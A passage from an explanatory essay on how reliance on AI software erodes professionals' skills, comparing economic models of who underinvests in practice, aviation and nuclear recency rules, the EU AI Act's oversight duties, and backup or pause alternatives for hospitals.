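If workers can't leave, the firm invests most in the least skilled. It needs only enough skill to cover the AI's failures, and that skill is cheapest to build from a low starting point. It invests less if it expects the AI to become more reliable. How well the AI performs while it works makes no difference in this version, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, skill also helps while the software works, so better software can replace that skill.

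Singh and colleagues show that if workers can leave but don't care much about learning, firms invest no more than this and usually less, much as Becker expected. But if workers choose jobs mainly for the skills they will gain, firms can recruit them by offering practice. Firms may then give the most practice to workers just below the AI's level, whose extra skill is worth most in the labour market. This could help a promising junior radiologist while leaving a weaker colleague to approve the software's answers.

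One firm may also benefit from training that another firm paid for. In an example with two identical firms, one invests fully in its workers and earns 7.465 per worker. The other invests nothing, later hires from the same pool, and earns 7.732 per worker, about 4% more. But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is weak evidence about a mature medical product.

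The model leaves out some important cases. It assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill whatever they do, which rules out the possible deskilling of top experts. In the main analysis, both firms also pay the same market wage, so workers can't pay for their training by accepting lower wages. Some employers do support practice in other ways. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

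### Who pays for knowledge that everyone uses?

Some benefits of practice go to people outside the organisation. Suppose a radiologist investigates an odd streak on an image and finds that a new scanner caused it. She can diagnose her own patient, and if she reports what she found, radiologists elsewhere can avoid being misled by such streaks. If software had immediately reported that her patient was healthy, she might never have investigated.

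Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a whole community in this position. Each person's effort produces knowledge about her own case and adds a little to general knowledge, but she is rewarded only for the knowledge about her case. When AI advises her on that case, she makes less effort and the community learns less. General knowledge also goes out of date, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

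In the model, advice about a case is useless without general knowledge, so a loss of general knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, which can reduce that knowledge further. General knowledge collapses completely, with no way for the community to recover, only if people respond so strongly to incentives that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%. If they respond less strongly, general knowledge settles at a lower level above zero, but that level approaches zero as the AI's advice becomes perfectly accurate.

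*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries often omit this condition. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how strongly people respond, but they say that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, can weaken the response by keeping effort from falling too far.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical groups of people who never overlap with the next generation. A real hospital has senior radiologists who can teach trainees what they know. This objection to the prediction of collapse is fair, but automation may also interrupt such teaching. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level work and so prevent novices from learning from experts.

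They also cite evidence that people ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public website for programmers, because they now ask AI. This shows that people share less in public, but it is weaker evidence that they know less, since many of the missing questions may have had well-known answers.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a drastic remedy: a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. If knowledge had fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice completely, then allow it up to a fixed level of accuracy. A patient would get worse advice today to preserve other people's knowledge, which is even harder to justify than withholding software from a small random share of patients. In the model, better sharing of what people learn avoids this drawback because it increases both knowledge and the reward for effort. AI that produces reliable new knowledge by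 itself, for example through automatic checks, would also prevent a total collapse.

Independent labels raise a similar problem. If one hospital pays its radiologists to read cases without the software, their labels may improve the model for every hospital that buys it. The developer could pay for these readings and spread the cost across its customers.

All three models are theoretical, and each explains a different reason for spending too little on practice.

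| Model | What it assumes about skill | Who spends too little |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Gan | It helps both while the software works and when it fails | Organisations that bear only part of the harm |
| Singh and colleagues | Workers take it to their next employer | Firms whose workers can leave and care little about learning |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The effort that builds it also adds to public knowledge | Individuals who earn nothing from what others learn |

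### What do existing rules require?

A rule requiring every employer to provide training removes the advantage a firm gets by skipping it. The United States has such rules for nuclear power and aviation.

An operator at a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence, according to the eCFR. This is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of full-time work. Gan and Gan add that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and that all licensed operators take an operating test every year. Operators also practise specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary.

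eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in flight or in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that a pilot who misses the deadline must requalify under the supervision of a check airman, an experienced pilot who assesses others. Requalifying includes a simulated engine failure at take-off and an instrument approach in the worst permitted conditions.

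These minimums ensure some recent experience, but not necessarily practice in the skills that automation replaces. A reactor operator could spend 56 hours watching a plant that runs smoothly. Three landings don't exercise the navigation skills that gave experienced pilots the most trouble in the simulator. The annual reactor test is a better safeguard because it measures what operators can do, although someone still has to choose the right faults to test.

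Regulators can also recommend practice without knowing whether it happens. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight, and that it was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

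The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of work but sets no minimum amount of practice. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

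As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how people should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how to verify that they could manage if part of the system were unavailable. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist as overseer and have no clear duty to check ten years later whether she can still read a mammogram without AI.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

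### When is it better to spend the money on something else?

Practised staff are one way to protect patients when the software fails. A hospital could also buy a second program from another supplier. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with strong software finds 21.5% of errors when that software fails. By their formula, a backup as good as the medium software would raise this to about 84% without any extra practice, compared with 75.0% for the best-practised staff in the simulation.

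A backup program helps only if it works when the main one fails. Two programs trained on the same faulty labels may miss the same cancers, and two suppliers may depend on the same data centre. A hospital would have to test both programs on the same cases and check what they have in common before it could safely let its staff's skill decline.

The hospital could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If the staff who had relied on strong software flagged 20% of good cases instead of 5%, they would find 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. The hospital could manage this for a few days if it had enough people to examine the extra patients, but the false alarms would worry many healthy people and might delay care for others.

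When software fails, waiting is often the simplest solution. A breast-screening service could postpone its readings for a day or two until the repair, usually with little harm, and a clinic could reschedule routine colonoscopies. But emergency staff can't make a patient with a head injury wait, and a pilot can't stop mid-flight, so these workers need skills they can use immediately.

The case for alternatives such as a pause or a reliable backup gets stronger as the required standard rises. At a 5% false-alarm rate, finding 90% of errors without software takes about 3.4 times the skill of staff who use medium software, and finding 99% takes 6.3 times their skill. Few organisations would pay for that much practice if either alternative were available.

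But a hospital can pause its service or switch to a backup only once it knows that something is wrong. To find errors that the software makes while it seems to be working, someone has to compare its answers with independent labels or later outcomes. A small group of well-practised readers could do this for a sample of cases, even if the hospital no longer had enough skilled staff to read every mammogram without the software.
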